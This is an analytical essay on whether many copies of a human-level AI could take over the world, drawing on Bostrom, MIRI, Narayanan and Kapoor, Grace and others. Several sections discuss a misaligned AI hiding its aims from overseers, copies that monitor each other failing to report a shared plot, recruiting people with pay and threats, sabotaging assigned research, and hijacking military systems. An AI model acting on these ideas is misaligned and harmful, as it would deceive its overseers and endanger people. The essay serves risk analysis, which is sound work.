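When the correlation between copies is 0.78, a team of 30 is equivalent to 1.27 independent votes, and a team of a million to 1.28. In line with this, going from 2 copies to 30 raised the accuracy of a majority vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test.

These figures need some care because the models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and most had to answer before explaining their reasoning. The two that reasoned first had a lower correlation and gained more from voting. Part of the correlation also comes from some questions being harder than others, which would affect a team of people too.

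Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Together the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, whereas simulated panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. On one test, all nine models were wrong on the same 5% of items. The comparison probably favours the people, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people share could not show up. It still suggests that AI teams have less varied judgement than human teams.

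How much shared errors would hurt a takeover depends on whether the copies can recognise success. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests on school mathematics, the chance that at least one copy had the right answer rose from 34% with one copy to 54% with 30. An attacker looking for a way into a server needs only one attempt to work and knows at once when it has. But if a plan depends on an army obeying orders, nobody can check beforehand whether it will, and a thousand copies that agree may all be wrong for the same reason.

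Shared blind spots can also weaken the defence. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. A company that uses copies of a model to watch other copies may miss errors for the same reason.

### One project, two workforces

Suppose a company needs 1,000 programmers to write a new air-traffic control system. It can hire people, or it can run 1,000 copies of an AI that is equally skilled and works at human speed. The figures are invented, but they show which costs depend on the kind of worker.

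Copying a software mind after it has learned a job almost eliminates the need to train others. If a newcomer needs three months to learn how a company's old system works, 1,000 people spend a total of 250 working years on this before they write anything. With software, one copy can learn the system in three months, and the other 999 can start from its saved state. If a tenth of the people resign each year, the company must also find and train 100 replacements, which it doesn't need to do with copies because they don't resign.

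AI copies need less management than people do, but they still need some. With one manager for every ten subordinates, 1,000 people need 100 team leaders, ten managers above them and a director. Part of these managers' work is catching people who shirk, bargaining over pay and settling rivalries. Copies with a common aim don't need this work done, but that aim has to be the company's. If the copies all want something else, the managers will not report it, because they are copies too. Patel expects the conflict to shift from inside the firm to between AIs that know everything about the business and shareholders who know almost nothing.

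Even when the workers are copies of one AI, somebody has to decide who does what. A thousand workers form 499,500 pairs, and a copy doesn't know what another did this morning just because they have the same weights. If a programmer changes how the system records altitude, everyone whose code uses altitude has to find out. Copies can send the message faster than people can and will probably misread it less often, since they attach the same meanings to words, but they still have to work out who needs it.

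Some steps also have to wait for others. Sotala describes this limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n workers, they finish 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one worker. If the system takes 1,000 working years and only 0.1% of that has to happen in sequence, 1,000 workers, human or software, need about two years, one for the sequence and one for the rest. A million copies would still need slightly more than one year. Only faster copies could shorten the sequence, and they would still have to wait for air-traffic controllers to try the system and for the regulator to approve it.

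Checking for mistakes may become harder when the reviewers are copies of one another. If each reviewer misses one fault in five, three reviewers with independent blind spots let through 0.8% of the faults, while three with identical blind spots let through 20%. Copies would fall between the two, and nearer to 20% if their oversights correlate as strongly as the answers in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests.

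If the project were a secret plot to take power, not having to secure each copy's loyalty would matter far more than not having to train each copy, since human plots often fail because of informers. But the plotters would find it harder to discover their own mistakes. Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that even a very efficient firm needs profits and losses to learn whether its plans make sense. A plot that has to stay hidden gets little such feedback, and if all the copies misjudge how people will react, they may not find out until they act.

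## Whether speed and numbers can replace better thinking

A million fast, loyal copies of an AI could do an enormous amount of work even if none were smarter than the best humans. Some writers expect the copies to get stuck on the same problems as people. Others reply that people became powerful mostly by pooling ordinary thinking, and that software could do the same.

### The dog and the prisoner

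The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like ours but much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though Vinge found it hard to say what. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not. Vinge added that a cleverly rewired dog might be different, so the dog is limited by the design of its mind rather than by a shortage of time.

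The same passage also contains a good argument for speed. Vinge was arguing that people could not make a powerful machine safe by locking it up. Suppose you are confined to your house, with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly than you. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your time you could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Ten years of planning would take about five minutes of the captors' time. The plan would still have to work almost on the first try, because a captor who took one minute to answer would keep you waiting nearly two years.

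Unlike the dog, which needs a thought it cannot have, the prisoner needs a plan that a clever person could find. Whether speed and numbers could suffice for a takeover depends on whether any necessary step is as far beyond the best human experts as human insight is beyond a dog. Vinge suspected that strong superhumanity would matter most in the long run, but he did not name such a step.

MIRI also puts the quality of thinking first. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the hard part is getting computers to solve a problem at all, and that volume and speed follow soon after. It estimates that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025, which is closer to a small nation than to a civilisation. Those instances did not threaten any government, but they had separate jobs and no common plan,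 so the example doesn't show whether they lacked the ability to do so or only the coordination.

MIRI's *The Problem* compares the least that a superintelligence could do to the output of a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed and make about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. MIRI expects a superintelligence to win a war for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the 11th century. At this pace, it would need five weeks to make the thousand years of technological progress that separate the two armies. MIRI also says digital minds should have "qualitatively better thoughts", but the argument about the armies doesn't depend on this. It would therefore still apply to AI no smarter than the best humans, if two hundred years of thinking really produced two hundred years of progress.

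It is also unclear how much power better thinking would bring. In his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

### The collective brain

Human brains tripled in size over the last few million years but have hardly changed since people invented farming, so most of the growth in human power needs another explanation. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, attribute it to networks of people who copy, combine and slightly alter each other's ideas. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, had both read the same two books and travelled among islands.

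Muthukrishna and Henrich also cite more systematic evidence. Pacific islands with larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. Larger cities produce more patents per person. In laboratory experiments, groups got better at difficult tasks over successive "generations" when newcomers could learn from several people, and lost skill faster when they could learn from only a few. Muthukrishna writes in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". But cities also attract inventive people, so the patent data don't establish how much the network itself contributes. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but their scale is tiny.

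A model by Henrich explains why size might matter. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person available, whose skill is z. Learners fall short by α on average, but they vary, and β measures how much. With the distribution that Henrich used, the best of N learners reaches an average skill of

z − α + β ln N.

The next generation copies that learner, so in a group of N learners, skill grows over the generations if β ln N is greater than α, and declines if the group is too small. If α is seven times β, the group needs about 1,100 learners to keep its skill from declining.

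Copying software loses nothing, so for AI copies α would be close to zero and even a small group could keep its knowledge. But copies that learn from the same material would also vary less, which would reduce β and slow any further growth. In this model, at least, running copies faster helps much more than adding copies. Going from a thousand copies to a million only doubles the gain per generation, whereas copies that run a hundred times faster get through a hundred times as many generations in the same time.

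Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, call diversity the fuel for combining ideas, and warn that a group with too many connections may lose it through conformity. Bostrom's billion copies that synchronise their memories every hour would run that risk. But software would escape another problem the paper describes in human groups. Because people have limited brains, they either specialise and struggle to understand each other, or learn a little about everything. An AI copy could know every field at an expert's level and still talk easily to the other copies.

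The writer David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their power came later, from culture. He uses this history to criticise the popular argument that people dominate chimpanzees because people are smarter, so a smarter AI would dominate people. Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024), a podcast episode based on Chapman's writing, adds that forecasts about AI depend on unstated models of what intelligence does in science, and that these models may be wrong. Chimpanzees also beat people at some mental tasks, including tests of working memory and a simple game of strategy, according to Collins (2016) in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that comparing one pair of species provides only one data point.

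Still, chimpanzees had as much time as humans and never built a steam engine. Muthukrishna and Henrich also give brains a role. Their conditions for accumulating culture include ancestors who were good at learning on their own and the ability to copy others accurately. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions when learners copied with more than 85% fidelity. If the simulated animals began by learning mostly on their own, the threshold rose to nearly 100%.

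Both sides would be right if there were a threshold of this kind. Adding more dogs or more years would achieve nothing because dogs are below it, while ordinary human minds are above it and can achieve a great deal together. An AI that matches human experts would also be above it. There may be a higher threshold that no person has crossed, as Vinge and MIRI suspect, but we can't tell from the history of our own species.

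But the copies would be competing against several billion people who can pool their knowledge. The economist Glen Weyl, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), describes governments, companies and religions as forms of superintelligence because they let large communities achieve what individuals cannot (a looser use of the word than Bostrom's). *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) credits legal, political and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds". AI copies could read about these institutions, but if they were plotting in secret, they could hardly hold open trials or publish their plans for criticism.

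### The arithmetic of search

Numbers replace insight most directly when the copies can guess and then check. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the copies can recognise a success, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of N copies independently has a probability p of finding an idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. An idea that one expert in a thousand would have (p = 0.001) therefore has about a 99% chance of turning up among 5,000 copies. If p is 0, as when a dog attempts a problem beyond its abilities, the chance stays at 0 however many copies try. If p is one in a million, 5,000 attempts have only a 0.5% chance of success, and reaching 99% takes about 4.6 million.

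AI already does this sort of search. Noah Smith (2026), in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on applying 20 techniques to 1,000 problems to see which ones can be solved. Smith also describes an automated laboratory, connected to GPT-5, that tested 6,000 combinations per round and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. A human researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, so one round equals roughly 20 years of work. Smith thinks AI may never judge or reason much better than people, but that human-level reasoning combined with a computer's speed and memory already amounts to superintelligence.

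The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies with shared weights are not. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model can produce the right kind of idea. If it can, each copy succeeds 10% of the time, and if it can't, no copy ever succeeds. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but 5,000 attempts now have only a 1% chance of success, because there is a 99% chance that no copy can succeed.

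Real copies fall between these extremes. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's mathematics tests, at least one of 30 copies found the right answer only 54% of the time, because some questions were too hard for the model. If the copies had been fully independent, at least one would almost always have been right. Giving the copies different notes, tools and instructions should help somewhat. Plotters could also bring in different models, but then they would have to trust AIs that may have different aims.

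Where copies can't check a plan in private, a failed attempt can also expose it. Nobody notices if a copy fails thousands of times to break into a program on its own machine, but a general who refuses to join a coup may report the conversation. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of exposing the plot, and that exposure ends it. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of success is then only

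p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.1, this is about 1%. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. Starting them all together would avoid warnings from earlier failures, but the AI would have more preparations to hide, and the attempts could all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how people behave.

Bostrom's view of what human-level ability could achieve also depends on whether there are opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he thought that a group with our present intelligence could eventually settle much of the accessible universe if it was patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and unopposed. A group of AIs might be coordinated enough, but it would have opponents during a takeover.

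### Which work suits a crowd

Some work divides well among many copies of an AI, while other work is a long series of steps that extra copies can't shorten. Either kind may also depend on one new idea and stop without it.

A takeover would include all of these. The table gives a rough classification.

| Task in a takeover | Kind of work | What helps most | Is there a cheap check? |
|---|---|---|---|
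| Finding flaws in software | Divides well | Numbers | Yes, if the copies can get the program |
| Earning money online | Divides well until the market is crowded | Numbers | Yes, the income |
| Recruiting individual people | Divides well | Numbers | No, because a refusal can expose the plot |
| Developing a new weapon | A chain of designs and tests, perhaps with one new idea | Speed, as far as the tests allow | Yes, but a slow one |
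| Building factories and robots | A chain with many physical steps | Existing factories and workers | Yes, but a slow one |
| Choosing when to act and keeping control afterwards | A chain that opponents can interrupt | Judgement and quick reactions | No |

Faster copies would shorten the thinking in a chain, but not the waiting. If a weapons project needs eight years of thought and two years of tests, then at 10,000 times human speed the thinking would take about seven hours and the tests would still take two years. MIRI accepts this limit, comparing it to a fast car that still has to wait in traffic, but replies that fast minds would plan as carefully as the designers of space probes, who run cheap simulations to avoid expensive tests. Those designers can do this partly because they know the laws of motion very well, and nobody understands a new disease, or a country whose government has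 just fallen, equally well.

It is harder to say whether numbers can supply a new idea. If Muthukrishna and Henrich are right that most inventions recombine existing ideas, many people have some chance of finding one once those ideas are in circulation, and the search formula applies. But they admit that their evidence about individual inventions is largely examples, because nobody has systematically analysed a random set of innovations. Breadth of knowledge should help. A reader whom Smith quotes points out that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rested on Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample would imply a strange kind of elliptic curve. An AI copy with expert knowledge of every part of mathematics might notice such links between distant parts, which few people know enough to see.

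Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagree about whether more scientists make more important discoveries. One used four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total number of advances stayed roughly flat. The commenter blames organisation, since a field can absorb only so many results. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, and one doubts that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The lists may also mislead, because compilers tend to pick a few highlights from each period. AI copies can read quickly, so they might cope better with too many results, but they could do less about a shortage of easy discoveries.

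Having many copies of an AI seems most useful for gathering money, access and information, and least useful for the decisions that would turn these into lasting control. More copies would not reliably improve the AI's judgement, though a plot might succeed with ordinary judgement if its opponents were slow or divided.

### If the copies do AI research

AI research is among the jobs that the copies could do, so they might soon build something smarter, and the cap would no longer hold. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument starts with a machine already far above the cap. But if Bostrom is right that each form of superintelligence could lead to the others, human-level AI could also lead to such a machine. In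 the terms of *Superintelligence 5*, a crowd of copies may lack the "direct reach" to do what a much better mind can do, but have the "indirect reach" to build that mind.

MIRI doubts that AI would stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to being able to beat any human player. Go is an unusually favourable case, because the program could play against itself and the rules determined who won. Ideas in AI research can be harder to test, since large training runs take months and need scarce chips. But researchers can test many smaller ideas within hours, so a crowd of AIs that guesses and checks should do much better at AI research than at politics.

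The objection is probably right as a forecast. But it also implies that minds no smarter than ours could be enough to start a catastrophe, because human-level copies would do the research that leads to the dangerous mind. They would not need to revolt or hide, since their employers would have assigned them that research. Preventing the catastrophe would therefore require controlling what human-level AI works on before a smarter system appears.

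The objection doesn't settle how long the cap would last or what the copies could do before it breaks. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* estimates that a three-year period of work on nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely. This is only a personal judgement, but people could use such a period to study the systems and prepare. The copies could use it too, and at a hundred times human speed, each would get 300 years of thinking in those three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons would be dangerous even if the AIs that designed them were no smarter than the best human experts.

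A misaligned AI might not want a smarter successor. MIRI argues that an AI with a goal will resist changes to that goal, and that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. A human-level AI that tried to build a superintelligence would face the same problem and might lose to its own creation. That risk would give it a reason to sabotage the research it was doing for its employers, or to try for power before another developer built a superintelligence.

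## Which steps need superhuman strategy or persuasion

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* lists them with what each was for:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself smarter.
- Strategising: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do.
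- Hacking: escaping, and stealing hardware, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research: building weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself, perhaps until it has all six superpowers. It then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping confinement if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that nobody can resist.

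Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if its ability is well above that of the rest of civilisation combined, so a single copy under the human-level cap has none. A hundred million copies might have some. If each hacked as well as a top human hacker, they would far outnumber the people who can do that. The same reasoning doesn't apply to strategy, because producing more competent plans doesn't produce a brilliant one.

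An AI may also be able to replace a missing superpower with more ordinary abilities or resources. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI that cannot improve itself could get human AI researchers to help. Plenty of money and human-level persuasiveness would probably be enough for that. The table shows whether similar substitutes might exist at six steps of a takeover.

| Step | Why it seemed to need superhuman ability | What a capped AI could use instead | What it would lose |
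|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding its aims | Overseers will test it and look for signs of a plot | Good behaviour, and overseers' limited attention | Any assurance of passing every check |
| Choosing the moment | A mistimed attempt could end the plan | Patience | Foresight, if anyone can have it |
| Recruiting people | It has no body and may start out confined | Pay, threats, promises, and people's reliance on its advice | The ability to win over a particular person |
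| Beating alert opponents | People start with the weapons, money and territory | Numbers, speed and surprise | The near-certainty of outwitting them |
| Inventing decisive weapons | It has to overpower existing armies | A large research workforce, or weapons that already exist | A sudden leap in technology |
| Keeping power | People would go on resisting | Loyal copies, human allies, and people's dependence on AI | The ability to do without people soon |

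### Hiding its aims

An AI would probably think of taking over the world long before it could do so. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that people can also imagine far more than they can do. For example, anyone can imagine owning every business in the world, though nobody could run more than a small fraction of them. An AI that stayed at human level might have the idea for years without the means to carry it out, and would have to hide it all that time.

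In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. Safety researchers who expect very capable systems to become powerful concentrate on giving them good aims, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful. Developers could give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the many writers on AI risk who assume that a superintelligence could hide its aims from any test. They regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have some advantages, such as being able to examine the inside of the system.

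*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AI to start improving itself rapidly within about two to ten years. They think using such controls against a hostile superintelligence would be like using ordinary internet security against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, but they accept that the controls are useful while AI is still close to human level. So two groups that disagree about most things both think overseers have a reasonable chance against AI no smarter than the best humans.

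The AI Futures Project notes that the CIA has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is. Such spies would have only human abilities. Overseers can examine an AI more closely than an employer can examine a spy, but they also have many more suspects. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance per day of giving itself away, there would be about 100 such slips a day among a hundred million copies. Overseers might still miss the pattern if the slips looked like ordinary mistakes.

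Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. In their example, an owner sends a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it. This would catch a clumsy system, but not one that behaved well until it had power. Behaving well in a minor job takes no superhuman ability, so this safeguard is about as weak against an AI no smarter than the best humans as it is against a superhuman one.

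### Choosing the moment

According to Karnofsky's summary in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a superintelligence would avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. To do that, it would have to predict how governments, armies and the public would react, perhaps years ahead.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), doubt that superhuman intelligence would help much with long-term strategy. They accept that AI may far outperform people in many fields and may one day make plans that last for years. But they argue that the further ahead anyone tries to predict, the more the outcome depends on things nobody can know. Heavy computation improves weather forecasts for days to weeks ahead, but further out it has little advantage over simple rules of thumb. They expect politics and business to be similar,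 because both involve large numbers of people who are hard to predict.

Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, members of parliament 0.7, mayors 0.6 and doctors 1.2. If quick information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

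The scores are weak evidence about strategy because they show who gets these jobs, not whether a much smarter person would do them better. Many clever people don't want to be mayor, and voters have reasons besides intelligence for choosing one. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would probably hire smarter ones if it helped. That is a fair point about companies, but it applies less to parliaments and not at all to minds outside the human range.

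More specifically, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason to think people have already reached the limit. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits had reached it. The political scientist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions. The AI Futures Project concedes, though, that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have little room for improvement.

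If Barak and Edelman are right, limiting an attacker to human-level ability would barely weaken it at this step. A superintelligence couldn't see far ahead either, so it would have little advantage over an AI that planned as well as a good general. Their argument is a reason to be less afraid of superintelligence, but not a reason to think a human-level AI would choose its moment badly.

An AI that cannot predict a crisis can still wait for one. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* points out that a digital mind does not die of old age, so it could plan over periods that people rarely consider. Waiting takes much less intelligence than foresight, but the AI needs somewhere safe to wait, because developers might replace it with a newer model or discover the plot.

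Another AI might also act first. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes two AIs that could each take over the world given enough time to prepare. Suppose one of them has a 5% chance of success now and would have a 40% chance in five years, but there is a 90% chance that the other will move first and shut it out. If it waits, its chance is only 4% (10% of 40%), so it does better to act now. Competition between AIs would therefore make early attempts more likely, and most would fail.

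### Recruiting people

Bostrom thought an AI would need social manipulation to escape confinement and win support. Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence would make an AI much more persuasive. They point out that being much smarter than a dog or a child helps surprisingly little when trying to talk the dog out of a bone or the child out of a toy.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also criticise a study of how persuasive language models are. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed something, and in others the cost was small, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so such tests reveal little about whether an AI could talk an officer into treason. The AI Futures Project replies that someone who had never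 left their native village could not have predicted how charismatic Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs would be. There may be better persuaders than any we have seen, but an AI capped at the level of the best humans would not be one of them.

An AI no more persuasive than a human can still recruit helpers with rewards and threats. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. They could also promise their helpers better treatment once AIs are in charge, or threaten the heads of companies that run many AIs. Criminals and intelligence services already recruit people in these ways without superhuman persuasion.

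Some people might free an AI without being persuaded to. Sotala lists several possible motives: making money or keeping up with competitors, committing crimes or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation, for example when close to death. An AI might also have control in practice without being formally freed. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by ignoring it.

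Some evidence suggests that people come to rely on AI without anyone deciding that they should. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion takes far less trust than carrying out a coup on its advice. But an AI that people consult every day can influence them without having to win an argument, and it can gain their trust just by giving good advice.

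Being limited to human-level persuasion matters more when a plot needs particular people than when anyone willing will do. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would help for money. A country of 50 million has 5,000 such people, and an AI with many copies could look for them, although every refusal might expose the plot. If the plot needs one of the ten people who can open a certain door, the chance that any of them is willing is only about 0.1%. Superhuman persuasion would solve this problem, but an AI without it would need a plan that doesn't require opening that door.

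### Opponents who have AI too

Barak and Edelman object to the chess comparison often used to support the usual argument, because it has a person playing alone against a machine, whereas people will use AI as well. They distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program that passes its tests, from AI that pursues its own strategy for years. People can judge the short-term work on its merits without trusting the system's long-term plans. The contest to consider is between people with short-term AI and an AI with long-term goals, which may also use short-term AI.

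Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another consisting entirely of AI. If most of the benefit of AI comes from the engineering, the two companies will be about equally good. Loss of control would require that only AIs with long-term goals are powerful in several key fields, which Barak and Edelman think is unlikely.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, similarly argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that for a large, one-off task such as a scientific project, it hardly matters whether an ability is part of one's own mind or in a separate tool, because getting out a tool such as a calculator takes so little time. But she expects agents to keep an advantage when things change quickly. A takeover would probably involve both kinds of task. People with AI tools might prepare as well as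 the attackers but react more slowly once fighting started.

The argument also assumes that the defenders' AI is trustworthy. Barak and Edelman say that AI with only short-term goals cannot want to take over the world, but concede in a footnote that training for short tasks might accidentally produce long-term goals. They expect this to be easier to prevent than bad goals in an AI meant to have long-term ones. If they are wrong, the AI engineers and advisers that the human chief executive relies on might be helping the AI they are meant to defend against.

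Grace also doubts that greater intelligence usually wins. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest advantage, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not run the world. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty matter too. She knows of no reason to expect a smarter party to overtake a less intelligent one that starts with more of these other advantages.

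This objection is even stronger if AI is capped at the level of the best humans. A superintelligent AI would at least have its intelligence to help offset humanity's head start, but a capped one would lack that advantage as well as property and legal rights, and people would have good reason not to trust it. If its owners kept everything it earned, it could not get richer by working, so it would have to steal what it needed or get people to provide it.

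AIs no smarter than the best humans could still have an advantage in numbers. Grace says that whether AIs could take over probably depends on how much total thinking they can do and how much of it they devote to taking over. AIs that were together slightly more capable than John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the 20th century, probably couldn't do it. AIs as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Capping the intelligence of each AI still leaves a huge range of possible combined capability between these two. For example, if each of a hundred million copies secretly spent 1% of its time on the plot, that would equal a million full-time plotters. The defenders could use the other 99% of the copies' time, provided that the work was honest.

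Defenders can use their AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Google, which added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which rejects their comparison with earlier technologies, also calls for defences to keep pace with attacks. So if the defenders were alert, united and able to trust their own AI, a capped attacker would probably lose. Superhuman strategy matters most at this step, because it would let the attacker win from a weaker position.

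### Inventing decisive weapons

Grace objects to the usual story, in which an AI invents a weapon that no army can resist, because inventing weapons is normally the work of whole societies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. So we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to match the project by itself, let alone do better.

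The objection applies to a single AI but not to a hundred thousand copies. Grace herself says that AIs that were together more capable than a large number of people might make great progress. If a big organisation can do the research, capping each AI at the level of the best humans hinders the attacker little. The copies would still need materials and somewhere to test their designs, and a weapons programme is harder to hide than a conversation.

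Some inventions might be too hard for any number of human experts. Grace gives an example from mathematics. If several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could do something that all of humanity could not. A single copy of an AI capped at the level of the best humans could not do this, and many copies working together might fail too. An attacker could not carry out a plan that required such an invention.

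But the plan may not require any invention. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without being especially clever. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. It suggests that hackers might take control of robots and autonomous systems that an army already uses. An AI that did this would need access, good timing, and perhaps one narrow superhuman skill, hacking.

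Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism does not cover whether an AI could get the access it would need for a takeover. They exclude military AI because much of it is classified and armies face different pressures from companies. That leaves a large gap in their case, since armies control the weapons that would make a takeover easiest.

Existing weapons have a drawback for an attacker that wants to rule, because a nuclear war would also destroy power stations, chip factories and the workers who run them. A superintelligence might invent a more precise weapon or rebuild quickly afterwards, but human-level AI would have to leave much of the economy intact.

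### Keeping power

An AI that took over would still depend on people. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he has a society around him. An AI that broke that society while taking it over would be closer to Alice's position than to Bob's.

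A superintelligence might avoid depending on human workers by quickly building an economy of its own. An AI no smarter than the best humans would need those workers until it had enough robots, and they could strike or sabotage the power supply. It would have to govern them, and human governments find governing difficult even when most citizens are willing to be governed.

If the AI's copies were loyal to each other, it could use them as officials and informers without fearing a coup. One copy for every hundred people on Earth would take about 80 million copies, fewer than the several hundred million that Karnofsky estimates. Such a system could watch people far more closely than any secret police has. But watching people does not stop them from cutting a cable, so the AI would still need robots or human police on the spot.

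Under gradual disempowerment, the AI would not have to suppress a revolt. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes people handing over one task after another despite knowing the risk, because the AIs are profitable and provide many things people want. Sotala adds that an AI that gained power this way might later find a way to become much more powerful. However, people might stop depending on AI once the dangers became clear, and then this route would fail.

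Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. This incentive should help against unreliable AI, but it offers less protection against AI that works well, since companies would have less and less commercial reason to check it. They admit that companies will constantly be tempted to let AI do whole jobs from start to finish, though they think the risks will discourage companies from going too far.

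### Decisive and major advantages

All six steps matter if the AI is trying to rule the world. It would then need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. Sotala introduced a lower standard, the major strategic advantage, which an AI has if its advantages are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. A catastrophe here means serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths.

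Causing mass deaths doesn't require lasting control, so an AI could do it even if it did not survive its own attack. It would still have to hide its preparations, but it would need fewer helpers than it would to take control, and its weapon would not have to defeat every army. Sotala calls the abilities that would be enough for serious harm "crucial capabilities", and discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI that is much better at some tasks than others might have one of these capabilities long before it could run a country. According to the publisher's summary of Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, such capabilities could appear anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence.

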